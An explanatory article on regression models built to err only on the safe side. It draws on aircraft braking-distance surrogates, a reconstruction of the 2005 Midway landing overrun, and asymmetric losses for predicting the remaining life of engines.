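# Regression that errs only on the safe side: overestimation by design and by calibration

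## What it means for a prediction to err on one side only

Regression predicts a number from other numbers. A regression model might take an aircraft's speed, its weight and the state of the runway, and return the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Engineers fit such a model to examples and usually judge it by the size of its errors, so an estimate ten metres too long counts the same as one ten metres too short. But a crew that expects to need 1,400 metres and needs 1,500 may run off the end of the runway, while an overestimate leaves runway to spare. The safe side is the direction of error that creates no hazard. For a stopping distance, a structural load or a probability of harm, it is overestimation. For the remaining life of an engine it is underestimation, and the same reasoning applies with the signs reversed.

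The examples often come from another computer model. The reference function, written *f*, is the true or trusted function, often a slow simulation. The surrogate, written *g*, is the fast learned model that stands in for it. Ducoffe (2022) explains in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that the aircraft maker Airbus wants surrogates on board because the models that its engineers develop and the authorities validate need too much memory, computing power and computing time for flight hardware.

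Memory limits alone can be reason enough to replace a table with an approximation. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses its advice from a table of scores for possible turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes, even after an earlier reduction by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics could hold less than 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Their neural network stored an approximation of the table in 2.4 megabytes. The first version took longer to run than the table, so they had to split the work among several smaller networks to make it faster.

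### The same average error on opposite sides

A car that brakes at a steady 5 metres per second squared needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. We use this formula as the reference function and compare three invented surrogates with it at four speeds. All distances are in metres.

| Speed (m/s) | Reference function | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
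| 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 40 | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| 30 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 92 |
| 40 | 160 | 162 | 158 | 158 |
| Mean squared error | | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean error | | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Underestimates | | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between prediction and reference. Every prediction in the table is off by 2 metres, so the three surrogates have the same mean squared error. However, A always errs on the safe side, B never does, and C overestimates on average but underestimates at the highest speed.

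Ducoffe reports that a braking-distance network underestimated the reference function in about 55% of test cases, even though its mean squared error was only 5.3. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so a roughly even split is unsurprising.

### Four strengths of claim

Engineers who call a surrogate "conservative" may mean any of four things, and the differences between them matter more than the word.

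The *average claim* is that the surrogate errs on the safe side on average. Surrogate C satisfies it. Designers can achieve this easily, for instance by training with an asymmetric loss, which penalizes errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other. But the claim does not rule out any individual failure. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, raise the same objection to the usual theoretical guarantees in machine learning, which bound an average loss.

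The *test-set claim* is that the surrogate never underestimated on a particular set of test inputs. For an aircraft simulation code with six inputs, Gauffriau and colleagues added 300 to every output in the training data, trained an ordinary network on the raised values, and found no underestimates on 75,000 random test inputs. This result doesn't rule out underestimates on other inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, similarly reject simulation as a guarantee because it covers a finite number of encounters, and an aircraft can meet others.

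Searching for bad inputs tests a network better than drawing inputs at random. However, Ducoffe (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification* that such attacks can reveal a network's flaws but still cannot establish that it has none. Even dense sampling can miss the worst case. Novello (2024) compared the error found by heavy sampling with a computed upper bound on the error for two test functions. Sampling found an error of 0.087 on a sine function, where the bound was 0.098, and 0.42 on a more rugged function, where the bound was 0.53. In each case, the true worst-case error may lie anywhere between the two figures.

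The *probabilistic claim* is that, for a random input *X* from a stated distribution, the surrogate underestimates with probability at most ε, or P(*g*(*X*) < *f*(*X*)) ≤ ε. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta defined safety this way in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020). Conformal prediction, which sets a bound from ranked errors on held-out data, also gives a probabilistic claim.

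A test set with no underestimates can support a probabilistic claim. If a surrogate underestimates on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that *n* independent draws all miss those inputs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 75,000 draws, that chance drops to 5% when ε is about 0.00004. So the aircraft network above underestimates on fewer than about one input in 25,000, with 95% confidence, provided that nobody chose the number 300 by looking at the test inputs. The 95% reflects chance in how the engineer collected the test set, while the one in 25,000 refers to the inputs the surrogate will receive afterwards. Whether that rate is good enough depends on the use. A function that runs once a second makes 25,000 predictions in about seven hours.

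The failure rate depends on the stated distribution of inputs. Suppose a surrogate for the braking car falls short only between 38 and 40 metres per second. If speeds are uniform between 0 and 40, it fails 5% of the time. If the range extends to 80 and the surrogate never falls short above 40, the same surrogate fails 2.5% of the time. For a driver who always brakes from 39, it fails every time. Ducoffe lists this dependence as a limitation, since with a uniform distribution the choice of domain determines what the percentage means.

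The *domain-wide claim* is that the surrogate never underestimates on a stated domain *D*, meaning *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*. It involves no probability or distribution, so it holds for the driver at 39 as well as for everyone else. Gauffriau and colleagues ask for this claim and for a formal theorem to support it.

### Why the domain-wide claim needs an assumption

Suppose an engineer has run the reference function at ten thousand inputs and the surrogate lies above it at every one. For any other input, there is a second function that matches the reference function at all ten thousand inputs but rises above the surrogate at that input. Both functions fit the samples equally well, so the engineer cannot tell from the samples which one the simulation computes. More samples narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but no finite number closes them.

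The surrogate is less of a problem, because engineers can inspect its weights and verification software can bound its output over a whole region. When the reference function is a black-box simulation, engineers can run it but cannot inspect how it works, so they need an assumption about *f* to relate its values between the samples to its values at them. They don't need one when the reference function is a finite table with a rule for reading between its entries, as in ACAS Xu, because the table and the rule fix every value.

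Monotonicity is one such assumption. Here, a function is monotone if it never decreases when any of its inputs increases. Stopping distance, for example, rises with speed. If a simulated car needs 90 metres to stop from a speed of 30 and 160 metres from a speed of 40, then it needs between 90 and 160 metres from any speed in between. A surrogate that returns 160 metres or more across that interval cannot underestimate there, even though only two speeds were simulated. Gauffriau and colleagues build on this with majoring points, a finite set of inputs and values such that any monotone function at or above them is at or above the reference function on the whole domain.

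With several inputs, monotonicity orders only some pairs of cases, because one case counts as larger than another only if it is at least as large in every input. A landing that is both faster and heavier than another needs at least as much runway, but monotonicity doesn't determine which needs more if one is faster and the other heavier. If raising an input lowers the output, as with braking force, the engineer can use its negative. An input whose effect changes direction partway through its range violates the assumption, though a change of variables sometimes fixes this.

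The other common assumption is a bound on steepness. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*·|*x* − *x*′|. Up to a speed of 40, the stopping distance of the example car rises by at most 8 metres for each extra metre per second, so *L* = 8 is valid. Since the distance at a speed of 30 is 90 metres, the distance at 35 is at most 90 + 8 × 5 = 130 metres. The true value is 122.5, and monotonicity alone gave a bound of 160. At a speed of 39, the steepness bound is 162 metres, which is looser than the 160 from monotonicity. If both assumptions can be defended, the smaller of the two bounds at each input is the better one to use.

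Monotonicity is easier to defend than a Lipschitz constant because it involves no number and permits sudden jumps, which occur in simulations that switch between regimes. A Lipschitz constant forbids jumps, and its value has to be justified. The steepest slope among the samples is not enough, because the reference function may be steeper between them. Training the surrogate differently does not change how steep the reference function is. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) treats an unrestricted Lipschitz constant in the surrogate as a problem, and Ducoffe describes constraints on a network's weights that limit it, but these constraints affect only the surrogate. A single pair of sampled inputs can refute either assumption, but proof has to come from the physics or the simulation's code.

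Even when the assumption is sound, the number of grid points needed grows rapidly with the number of inputs. A regular grid with ten values for each of six inputs has a million points. Ducoffe presents a network that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, and just two values for each load make about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Gauffriau and colleagues therefore restrict their method to a moderate number of inputs for most functions. Probabilistic claims are weaker, but much of their appeal is that they can avoid this growth. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, which deals with the stability of classifiers under small changes of input, presents a method that requires a number of samples independent of the number of inputs.

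### Safety without tightness is worthless

A constant surrogate satisfies the domain-wide claim if its value is high enough. Between speeds of 0 and 40 metres per second, the example car never needs more than 160 metres, so a surrogate that always returns 160 never underestimates. Because the distance increases with speed, one run of the simulation at the top speed is enough to find this maximum. But the surrogate is useless, since it returns 160 metres even at 10 metres per second, where the true distance is 10. At the four speeds in the table, its root mean squared error is about 102 metres, against 2 for surrogate A, which also never underestimates.

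Tightness is how close a safe prediction stays to the reference function, and a claim of safety is nearly meaningless without a figure for it. If a model never underestimates, the root mean squared error measures tightness reasonably well, because all the error is overshoot. The largest overshoot also matters if a single very long prediction would lead a crew to divert or a designer to add weight.

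In Gauffriau and colleagues' tests on their aircraft code, an ordinary network had a root mean squared error of 3.3 and was at or above the reference function on 65.1% of test inputs. A network with 300 added to its training values reached 100%, with an error of 302.6. Their own network, which has a proof for the whole domain, also reached 100%, with an error of 309.3. Nearly all of the loss of accuracy came from keeping predictions at or above the reference on the test set, and proving this for the whole domain added about 2% to the error. That comparison depends on the choice of 300, because a smaller addition might have passed the same test with less overshoot. They do not give the unit or the range of the output, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging the practical effect of the overshoot. They say that the aircraft compares the output with a threshold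 before it launches a certain action, and that it launches that action less often with the overestimating surrogate.

### Error against the reference function and error against the world

All four claims compare the surrogate with the reference function, not with the car's actual stopping distance. Suppose the example car brakes on a wet road, where it can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared. From 40 metres per second, it now needs 200 metres to stop, but the reference function still gives 160 and surrogate A gives 162. The surrogate's error is +2 metres against the reference function, whose own error against the actual distance is −40 metres, so the prediction is 38 metres too short. Proving that *g* never falls below *f* would not reduce this shortfall.

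In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates a surrogate's error from that of the reference model it approximates. For surrogates, it adopts definitions under which verification compares a model with a reference model and validation compares it with empirical data. EASA warns that using a surrogate in place of a physics-based model is "another step away from reality". Applicants should therefore document the reference model's accuracy and the uncertainty the surrogate adds, and reduce that added uncertainty. The surrogate's accuracy should match the reference model's credibility, or something else should compensate for the difference.

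If engineers know that the reference function underestimates the true value by at most some amount, they can add that amount to the surrogate, though this makes the estimate less tight. A reference function may also already contain a generous margin, in which case a surrogate that dips slightly below it is still safe. So showing that the surrogate never falls below the reference anywhere in the domain is neither sufficient for safety on the road nor always necessary. It is useful because it separates checking the surrogate from justifying the reference. Where an authority has already accepted the reference function, a manufacturer who can show this does not have to argue about the brakes again.

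## Landing distance: the Midway overrun of 2005 and the margins added since

On the evening of 8 December 2005, Southwest Airlines flight 1248 landed in snow at Chicago Midway International Airport, ran off the end of the runway at about 53 knots and hit a car on a public road, killing a child in the car. Before landing, the pilots had calculated that their Boeing 737 would stop on the runway. They used conventional performance software, not a learned model, and it erred on the dangerous side by underestimating the stopping distance. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), contains enough detail to reconstruct the calculation. The software worked in feet; 1,000 feet is about 305 metres.

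### What the pilots calculated

Every Southwest cockpit carried a laptop for performance calculations. Pilots entered the runway, wind, aircraft weight, temperature, altimeter setting and braking action, which is a grade (good, fair, poor or nil) that pilots give the runway after landing. The program calculated the landing distance and subtracted it from the 5,826 feet of usable runway to get the stopping margin, the runway left when the aircraft stops. Southwest let its pilots land with any positive margin.

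The first officer ran the program once for fair braking and once for poor. With the automatic brakes at their maximum setting, it displayed margins of 560 feet and 40 feet. Two of its inputs erred slightly on the safe side. The pilots had entered a weight of 119,700 pounds, but the aircraft weighed 118,280, and the program assumed touchdown 1,500 feet along the runway, but the wheels touched at about 1,250. The inputs for tailwind, braking action and reverse thrust erred on the unsafe side.

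The screen showed the 8-knot tailwind. But Southwest did not allow landings on a poor runway with a tailwind above 5 knots, and when the wind exceeded a limit, the program used the limit in its calculation. The 40-foot margin was therefore for a 5-knot tailwind. With 8 knots, the margin would have been −260 feet, shown in white digits on a red block. The screen warned that the wind was over the limit but did not indicate that the margin was calculated for a different wind. The flight recorder later showed a tailwind of between 8 and 9 knots at touchdown.

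The same cap probably explains why, at the lowest automatic brake setting, the program's two screens showed a shortfall of 810 feet for fair braking but only 730 feet for poor, as if the aircraft would stop sooner on the more slippery surface. The tailwind limit for fair braking was 10 knots, so the program would have used the full 8. Landing distance should never fall as the runway gets more slippery, so a simple check that the output was monotone would have exposed the fault.

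Controllers told the pilots that braking was fair or good on the first half of the runway and poor on the second. Southwest's policy was to use the worse grade, which together with the tailwind ruled out the landing, but the pilots didn't know about this policy and treated the runway as closer to fair. Southwest had also programmed the laptop with more favourable braking data than Boeing recommended for any grade below good. The airport's friction-testing vehicle measured 0.67 half an hour before the accident, a value that one expert witness associated with a bare, dry runway, and 0.40 just afterwards, which another considered fairly good. But the NTSB worked out from the flight recorder that the aircraft's braking ability was about five times worse than on a bare, dry runway.

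The program already included reverse thrust, which directs engine air forwards to slow the aircraft, in its calculation for this model of 737, but not for the two older models that the same pilots flew. The accident pilots thought the program left it out for all three, so they expected to stop several hundred feet earlier than the screen showed. Until a week before the accident, two of the three relevant passages in the company's manual contained the same mistake. The pilots were uneasy about a margin of 40 feet, but they believed the figure was cautious.

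| Stopping margin (feet) | Fair braking | Poor braking |
|---|---|---|
| As displayed to the pilots | 560 | 40 |
| Southwest's data with the 8-knot tailwind | 560 | −260 |
| Boeing's data with the 8-knot tailwind | −260 | −2,070 |

If we treat Boeing's data as the reference function, the laptop underestimated the landing distance by 820 feet for fair braking and by 2,110 feet for poor braking. The tailwind cap accounts for 300 feet of the larger error, and the choice of braking data accounts for the other 1,810 feet.

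### How much the late reverse thrust explains

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use reverse thrust in time. Neither pilot had landed with automatic brakes before. The captain told investigators that he had trouble moving the reverse thrust levers and that the brakes then distracted him from trying again. The first officer noticed and moved the levers himself. The reversers were fully open 18 seconds after touchdown, compared with 4 seconds on each of the four Southwest 737s that had landed shortly before.

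To isolate the effect of this delay, the NTSB simulated the landing with the same runway surface and tailwind but varied the use of reverse thrust.

| Use of reverse thrust | Simulated stopping point |
|---|---|
| As in the accident: late, then held at maximum | 753 feet past the end |
| Southwest's routine procedure: prompt, reduced from 80 knots | 1,351 feet past the end |
| Boeing's procedure: prompt, reduced from 60 knots | 531 feet past the end |
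| Maximum after 2 seconds, held until the aircraft stops | 271 feet before the end |

The delay lengthened the landing by 1,024 feet, the difference between the first and last rows, and without it the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. However, a crew that followed Southwest's routine procedure would have overrun by even more than the accident crew, because the procedure called for reducing reverse thrust while the aircraft was still fast. The displayed margins were therefore far too large for a landing flown as the company taught it.

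They were roughly right only for the best landing in the table. Even for that landing, about 250 of the 271 feet came from touching down earlier than the program assumed. The NTSB listed the program's hidden assumptions and the absence of any safety margin on arrival among the contributing causes. Southwest later changed the display to show how much reverse thrust the calculation includes, and to show no margin when the tailwind is over the limit.

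### The 15% margin

Airlines already used large margins before departure. Under the US rules described by the NTSB, they took the landing distance from tests on a dry runway without reverse thrust and multiplied it by 1.67 for a dry runway or 1.92 for a wet one. Flight 1248 passed this check before it left Baltimore. But the check relies on forecasts, and no US rule required a second calculation near arrival or set a margin for one.

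In June 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would require airlines to assess the landing distance on arrival and add at least 15%. The industry objected, and in August the FAA recommended the same margin while it prepared a formal rule. Southwest adopted the recommendation.

The 15% figure came from older rules. The US factor for wet runways is the dry factor plus 15%, and European operating requirements already included a 15% margin for contaminated runways (those covered by snow, ice, slush or standing water). At the NTSB's hearing, the FAA acknowledged that no specific collection of data had substantiated the number. The NTSB still considered a defined margin necessary, and in October 2007 it urged the FAA to immediately require the 15% margin on arrival, which was still voluntary in the United States.

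Two overruns on snowy runways earlier that year show the limits of voluntary advice and of margins generally. The airline whose aircraft overran at Cleveland in February did not require its pilots to assess the landing distance on arrival. The airline whose aircraft overran at Traverse City, Michigan, in April required an assessment with a 15% margin, but the crew skipped the calculation, which would have shown that they needed to divert.

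For flight 1248, a 15% margin would have ruled out the landing, even with all the software's faults. A stopping margin of 560 feet on a 5,826-foot runway means a calculated distance of 5,266 feet. Adding 15% gives 6,056 feet, 230 feet longer than the runway. For poor braking, the calculated distance of 5,786 feet becomes 6,654 feet.

But a 15% margin would not have covered the error in the calculation for fair braking. In the simulation of the accident, the aircraft needed 6,579 feet, 25% more than the calculated 5,266. On a 6,100-foot runway, the calculated distance plus 15% would have fit with 44 feet to spare, but the aircraft would have overrun by 479 feet. With Southwest's routine use of reverse thrust, the aircraft would have needed 36% more than the calculated distance.

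A percentage margin can also be too small on short landings, because some errors do not shrink with the distance. Boeing's recommended touchdown zone runs from 1,000 to 2,000 feet along the runway. If the calculation assumes touchdown at 1,500 feet, a pilot who lands at the far end of the zone uses 500 feet more runway than calculated. For a calculated distance of 3,000 feet, the 15% margin is only 450 feet.

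The opposite problem arises when the calculation is accurate. Suppose that on a dry runway the calculated distance is 5,200 feet and the true distance is always within 200 feet of it. The margin raises the requirement to 5,980 feet, so the crew may not use Midway's 5,826-foot runway, even though they would always stop with at least 426 feet left. The NTSB found in its performance study that landing distance is less sensitive to changes in wind and delays in reverse thrust on dry or wet runways than in the snow that night. A margin that varied with the surface would therefore waste less runway and protect better, but choosing its values requires records of the calculation's typical error on each surface.

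### Predicting the stopping point during the approach

A calculation made several minutes before landing cannot account for a late touchdown or an approach flown too fast, so runway overrun awareness and alerting systems repeat it as the aircraft comes in. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's specification *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* describes how, from a given height above the runway, the system uses the aircraft's energy to predict in real time where it will stop and compares that point with the end of the runway. If there is a risk of an overrun, it alerts the crew both in the air, while they can still abandon the landing, and on the ground, while they can still brake harder or apply more reverse thrust. Manufacturers may add automatic braking. A learned braking-distance model could be used to make repeated onboard estimates of this kind.

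At Midway, an alert on the ground might have prompted the pilots to open the reversers sooner. It is less certain that an alert would have sounded in the air, because the prediction depends on how slippery the runway is. EASA requires the systems to cover at least dry and wet runways in normal landing configurations, so a manufacturer can meet the minimum without covering snow.

In December 2017, EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published ED-250, *Minimum Operational Performance Standard for a Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System*. It sets out the characteristics and minimum performance of the equipment for designers, manufacturers and certification authorities. In its guidance, EASA tells manufacturers to take account of either ED-250 or its own accepted means of compliance.

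The European requirement applies only to newly built large aeroplanes in commercial air transport. EASA first planned for it to take effect around the end of 2023, but allowed more time after learning that some manufacturers had not started to develop a system. The regulation adopted in 2020 set the date at 1 January 2025. EASA's *Opinion No 05/2024* (2024) then proposed a further postponement and left the decision to the European Commission. According to FlightGlobal, the proposed date was 1 July 2026, and manufacturers blamed supply problems, late starts and unexpected difficulties with certification.

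In Britain, UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* applies to aircraft that receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2026. UK CAA's *Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)* (2025) announced a general exemption, now expired, that delayed the requirement until 30 June 2026.

Manufacturers are still catching up. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported European approval for Embraer's system in July 2026. Dubois's *Airbus Develops A220 Runway Overrun Prevention System* reports that Airbus plans to introduce one on the A220 in 2027. That is after both the proposed European date and the end of the British exemption.

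### What caution costs

Three Southwest 737s landed at Midway before flight 1248, in similar winds and with the word "poor" in their braking reports. Under the company's policy on mixed reports, their crews should also have diverted, but all three planes stopped on the runway. Strictly applying the policy would have sent their passengers to another city without preventing an overrun. Flight 1248's own alternates were St. Louis and Kansas City, both hundreds of miles away.

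However, these safe landings are weak evidence that the policy was too strict. Four Southwest 737s landed in the 21 minutes before the accident. All were lighter than the accident aircraft, and three of the crews used maximum reverse thrust. Even so, one aircraft turned off the runway at the last taxiway before the end, and the other three turned off at the end.

A less visible drawback is that people adjust for caution they think is built into a number. The pilots of flight 1248 did this when they mentally added several hundred feet for reverse thrust. Safe landings by others can also make pilots take a limit less seriously. The NTSB thought the earlier arrivals had probably influenced the crew's decision and made them less inclined to see their own landing as a breach of company guidance.

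Alerts can become less effective for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that one landing in a million would end in an overrun without a warning, and that a system catches all of these but also sounds on one safe landing in 10,000. Crews would hear about 100 false alerts for every real one, and most pilots would only ever hear false ones. They may then hesitate when an alert is real, and the alert on the ground leaves only seconds to act. Making the system less cautious would reduce false alerts, but it would also miss some real overruns unless its predictions became more accurate.

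## Remaining life of aircraft engines: scores that penalise one direction more

An airline that knows how many flights an engine has left can schedule its overhaul in advance. Here it is safer to underestimate. If a model predicts 40 more flights for an engine that has 60 left, the airline overhauls it sooner than necessary. If the engine has only 20 left, it may fail in service. Engineers call the first prediction early and the second late.

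Few real engines run to failure with their sensors recording, so much of the research uses simulated ones. C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is a NASA program that simulates a large commercial turbofan. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) used it to simulate engine wear in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear and then loses airflow and efficiency at an exponential rate. A health index tracks the smallest of several operating margins, and the engine fails when the index reaches zero. Whether a prediction is late therefore depends on the simulation's definition of failure, and a real engine may fail at a different point.

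NASA's four public data sets, FD001 to FD004, each contain 100 to 260 engines for training and about as many for testing. The simplest has one kind of fault and one operating condition, and the hardest has two kinds of fault and six operating conditions. The training records run until the engine fails, but the test records stop earlier, and the model must predict how many cycles (flights) remain.

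### The scoring rule of 2008

Saxena and colleagues' data first served in a competition at the 2008 Prognostics and Health Management conference. The organisers scored each engine by *d*, the predicted life minus the true life:

- if *d* < 0 (early), the penalty is exp(−*d*/13) − 1;
- if *d* ≥ 0 (late), the penalty is exp(*d*/10) − 1.

The score is the sum of the penalties over all test engines, so a lower score is better. Researchers still use it, for example in *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for models trained across separate data holders.

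| Size of error (cycles) | Penalty if early | Penalty if late | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 46 | 147 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2,190 | 22,025 | 10 |

For small errors, the rule penalises late predictions only mildly more than early ones. A prediction 26 cycles early gets the same penalty as one 20 cycles late. The exponential growth matters more, because one engine predicted 50 cycles late adds as much penalty as 23 engines predicted 20 cycles late. A team can therefore greatly improve its score by reducing a few very large errors, even if its predictions are late just as often.

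The competition results fit this. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) lists the ten best entries on the final set of 435 engines. If its "false negatives" are late predictions, as is usual in this field, the winner was late on 32% of the engines and the other nine on between 23% and 65%. The entry with the fewest late predictions came third because its errors were larger overall.

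The winning team also capped its predictions to reduce the risk of penalties for late ones. The organisers had anticipated such caps and changed the mix of true remaining lives in the final set to test for them. Capping the training labels has since become standard. Researchers commonly label every engine with more than about 125 cycles left as having exactly 125, since a healthy engine's sensor readings are of little use in predicting when it will fail. This keeps predictions for healthy engines low but does little to prevent overestimates for an engine with 30 cycles left.

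### What an asymmetric loss produces

The score used to evaluate a model can differ from the loss used to train it. *CruiseBench* (2026), another engine benchmark, trains on mean squared error and applies the 2008 rule only afterwards, so nothing in the training pushes predictions towards the early side.

Suppose many engines show identical sensor readings but have remaining lives spread evenly between 50 and 150 cycles. The model has to give all of them the same prediction. We can work out which prediction minimises each loss and how often that prediction is late.

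| Training loss | Best prediction (cycles) | Late predictions | Root mean squared error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 50% | 29 |
| The 2008 rule | 93.5 | 43% | 30 |
| Squared error, late errors weighted 99 times | 59.1 | 9% | 50 |
| Absolute error, late errors weighted 99 times | 51 | 1% | 57 |

The last row uses the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, which applies a fixed penalty per cycle of error that depends on the direction. Raising the prediction slightly adds 99 units of loss per cycle for every engine whose remaining life is already overestimated and removes 1 unit per cycle for every other engine. The two effects balance when 99 times the share of late predictions equals the share of early ones, which happens when 1% are late. The best prediction is therefore the 1st percentile of remaining life. For a stopping distance, reversing the weights would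 give the 99th percentile.

If a score penalises underestimates by τ per unit and overestimates by 1 − τ per unit, the best prediction is the τ-quantile, the value that the true outcome falls at or below with probability τ. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) gives the example of τ = 0.2, which penalises overshooting a tree's height four times as much as undershooting it, so the best prediction is the 20th percentile of height.

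The third row weights squared errors instead, which makes the best prediction an expectile. An expectile balances the weighted total size of the errors on each side, so the share of late predictions depends on how the lives are distributed. With weights of 99 to 1, 9% of predictions are late if the lives are evenly spread and about 4% if they follow a bell curve. Both figures are well above the 1% that an engineer might expect from those weights.

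The 2008 rule barely changes anything in this example. A model that minimised it perfectly would still be late for 43% of the engines.

### Why neither loss gives a bound

A model that predicts the 1st percentile exactly is still late for one engine in a hundred, the ones that wear out fastest. Raising the weight from 99 to 999 reduces the share to one in a thousand, but no finite weight guarantees that it reaches zero. In the example above, a prediction of 50 cycles would never be late, but we know that only from our assumption that no engine fails sooner, not from the training loss.

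The quantile result also assumes that the model can represent any function and is trained on the true distribution of outcomes, but a real model has a limited form and limited data. FD001 has 100 training engines, so even if all of them were in the same state, a single engine would determine the 1st percentile. A flexible network can also underestimate remaining life on every training example and still overestimate it on new ones.

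*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) tested quantile regression on intervals meant to contain the true strength 90% of the time. Over 50 repetitions they contained it 76.5% of the time, so they missed more than twice as often as intended. Conformal methods reached 91% to 93%. The quantile regression intervals were also wider than those of any other method tested, which shows that wide intervals can still be badly calibrated. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) calls this difficulty a fundamental limitation of estimating quantiles from finite data.

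A surrogate of a deterministic simulation is slightly different, because the reference function returns one value for each input. Every quantile equals that value, and a perfect surrogate would return it whatever the loss weights. The asymmetric loss therefore affects only the surrogate's fitting errors, making those on the unsafe side less likely but not impossible. Gauffriau and colleagues also use an asymmetric loss with their majoring points, but their guarantee depends on those points and on the network's monotone design.

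### What recent studies report

The share of late predictions would show most directly whether an asymmetric loss makes a model safer, but recent studies often leave it out.

Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*, offer the cleanest comparison, although their data are 10,000 synthetic records of industrial machines rather than aircraft engines. They trained two identical networks with asymmetric squared losses. One loss penalised overestimates of remaining life about six times as heavily as underestimates, and the other twice as heavily. The first network predicted systematically shorter lives, as intended, and was slightly more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 32.85 against 33.55.

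That is surprising, because the milder loss should leave predictions nearer the average, where squared error is lowest. Mountasir and colleagues trained both networks briefly and with little tuning, so the difference may be due to chance in training. Both networks also explained less than 15% of the variation in remaining life. The experiment shows that the loss moves predictions in the safe direction, but the paper does not report how many were still late.

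Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, trained a network directly on the 2008 rule and tested it on the 100 test engines of FD001. The network had a root mean squared error of 17.5 cycles and a score of 922. Abdullah says that most of the errors were early and presents this as a safety advantage, but the predictions were 1.1 cycles late on average. These can both be true if the late errors were fewer but larger, which would be bad for safety. If errors with this spread followed a bell curve, the score under the 2008 rule would be lowest when predictions were about 5 cycles early on average, and 39% of them would still be late.

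Abdullah compares the network with an earlier one trained on ordinary squared error, which had a root mean squared error of about 16.3 and a score of about 980. On these figures, the network trained with the asymmetric loss had a 7% larger error and a 6% better score. But the evidence for any gain is weak, because the two networks also differ in design, and elsewhere Abdullah gives the new network's score as 1,167 and calls that better than 980, although lower scores are better.

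Greater accuracy seems to help the score far more. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tested five types of model on the same engines. When they tuned the models for accuracy alone, the average error was 13.2 cycles and the average score was 256. The two studies cap remaining life at different values, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but the gap is large.

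In their main experiment, Hakyemez and Gökhan tuned each model's settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, for accuracy, for the 2008 score, or for both together. Accuracy on the four C-MAPSS sets was nearly the same whichever target they used. The gap between the shares of early and late predictions averaged 9.06 percentage points after tuning for accuracy and 9.11 after tuning for the score. A gap of 9 points means a split of roughly 45 to 55, so about half the predictions were late in both cases. Hakyemez and Gökhan do not report which share was larger, so the late share may have changed by as much as 9 points or not at all.

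Tuning for both goals reduced the gap by a third, which Hakyemez and Gökhan count as an improvement. For safety, though, an even split between early and late predictions is the wrong target, because a model whose predictions were always early, and so safe, would have a gap of 100 points.

They also used records from 2,444 real hard drives that had failed in data centres. Tuning for the score halved it, from 55,431 to 27,641, while the share of variation that the models explained fell from 34% to 22%. The gap between the shares of early and late predictions stayed below 4 points, so the share of late predictions can have changed by only 2 or 3 points. If the models were tested on the same data, most of the improvement must have come from smaller extreme errors. The test data may have differed, though, because the root mean squared error also fell, from 13.7 to 11.8 days, and on a fixed test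 set it should rise when a model explains less of the variation. At best, tuning for the score made the dangerous errors smaller but hardly reduced their number.

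## A neural network built to overestimate a monotone function

To rule out all dangerous errors, Gauffriau and colleagues combine a finite list of majoring points with a network that is monotone by design. After training, an engineer can check the list one entry at a time.

A second network, built with the inequalities reversed, never overestimates, and the two together give an interval that always contains *f*(*x*).

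### Majoring points and covers

Majoring points for *f* on a domain *D* are input-value pairs (*a*₁, *b*₁), …, (*a*ₘ, *b*ₘ) such that every monotone function *g* with *g*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ *b*ᵢ for all *i* also satisfies *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*) for all *x* in *D*.

If *f* has a maximum on the domain, a single majoring point is enough. It pairs the lowest corner of the domain, where every input has its smallest value, with that maximum. But the surrogate is then at least as loose as a constant equal to that maximum. The aim is therefore to keep each *b*ᵢ only slightly above *f*(*a*ᵢ) without using so many points that training becomes impractical.

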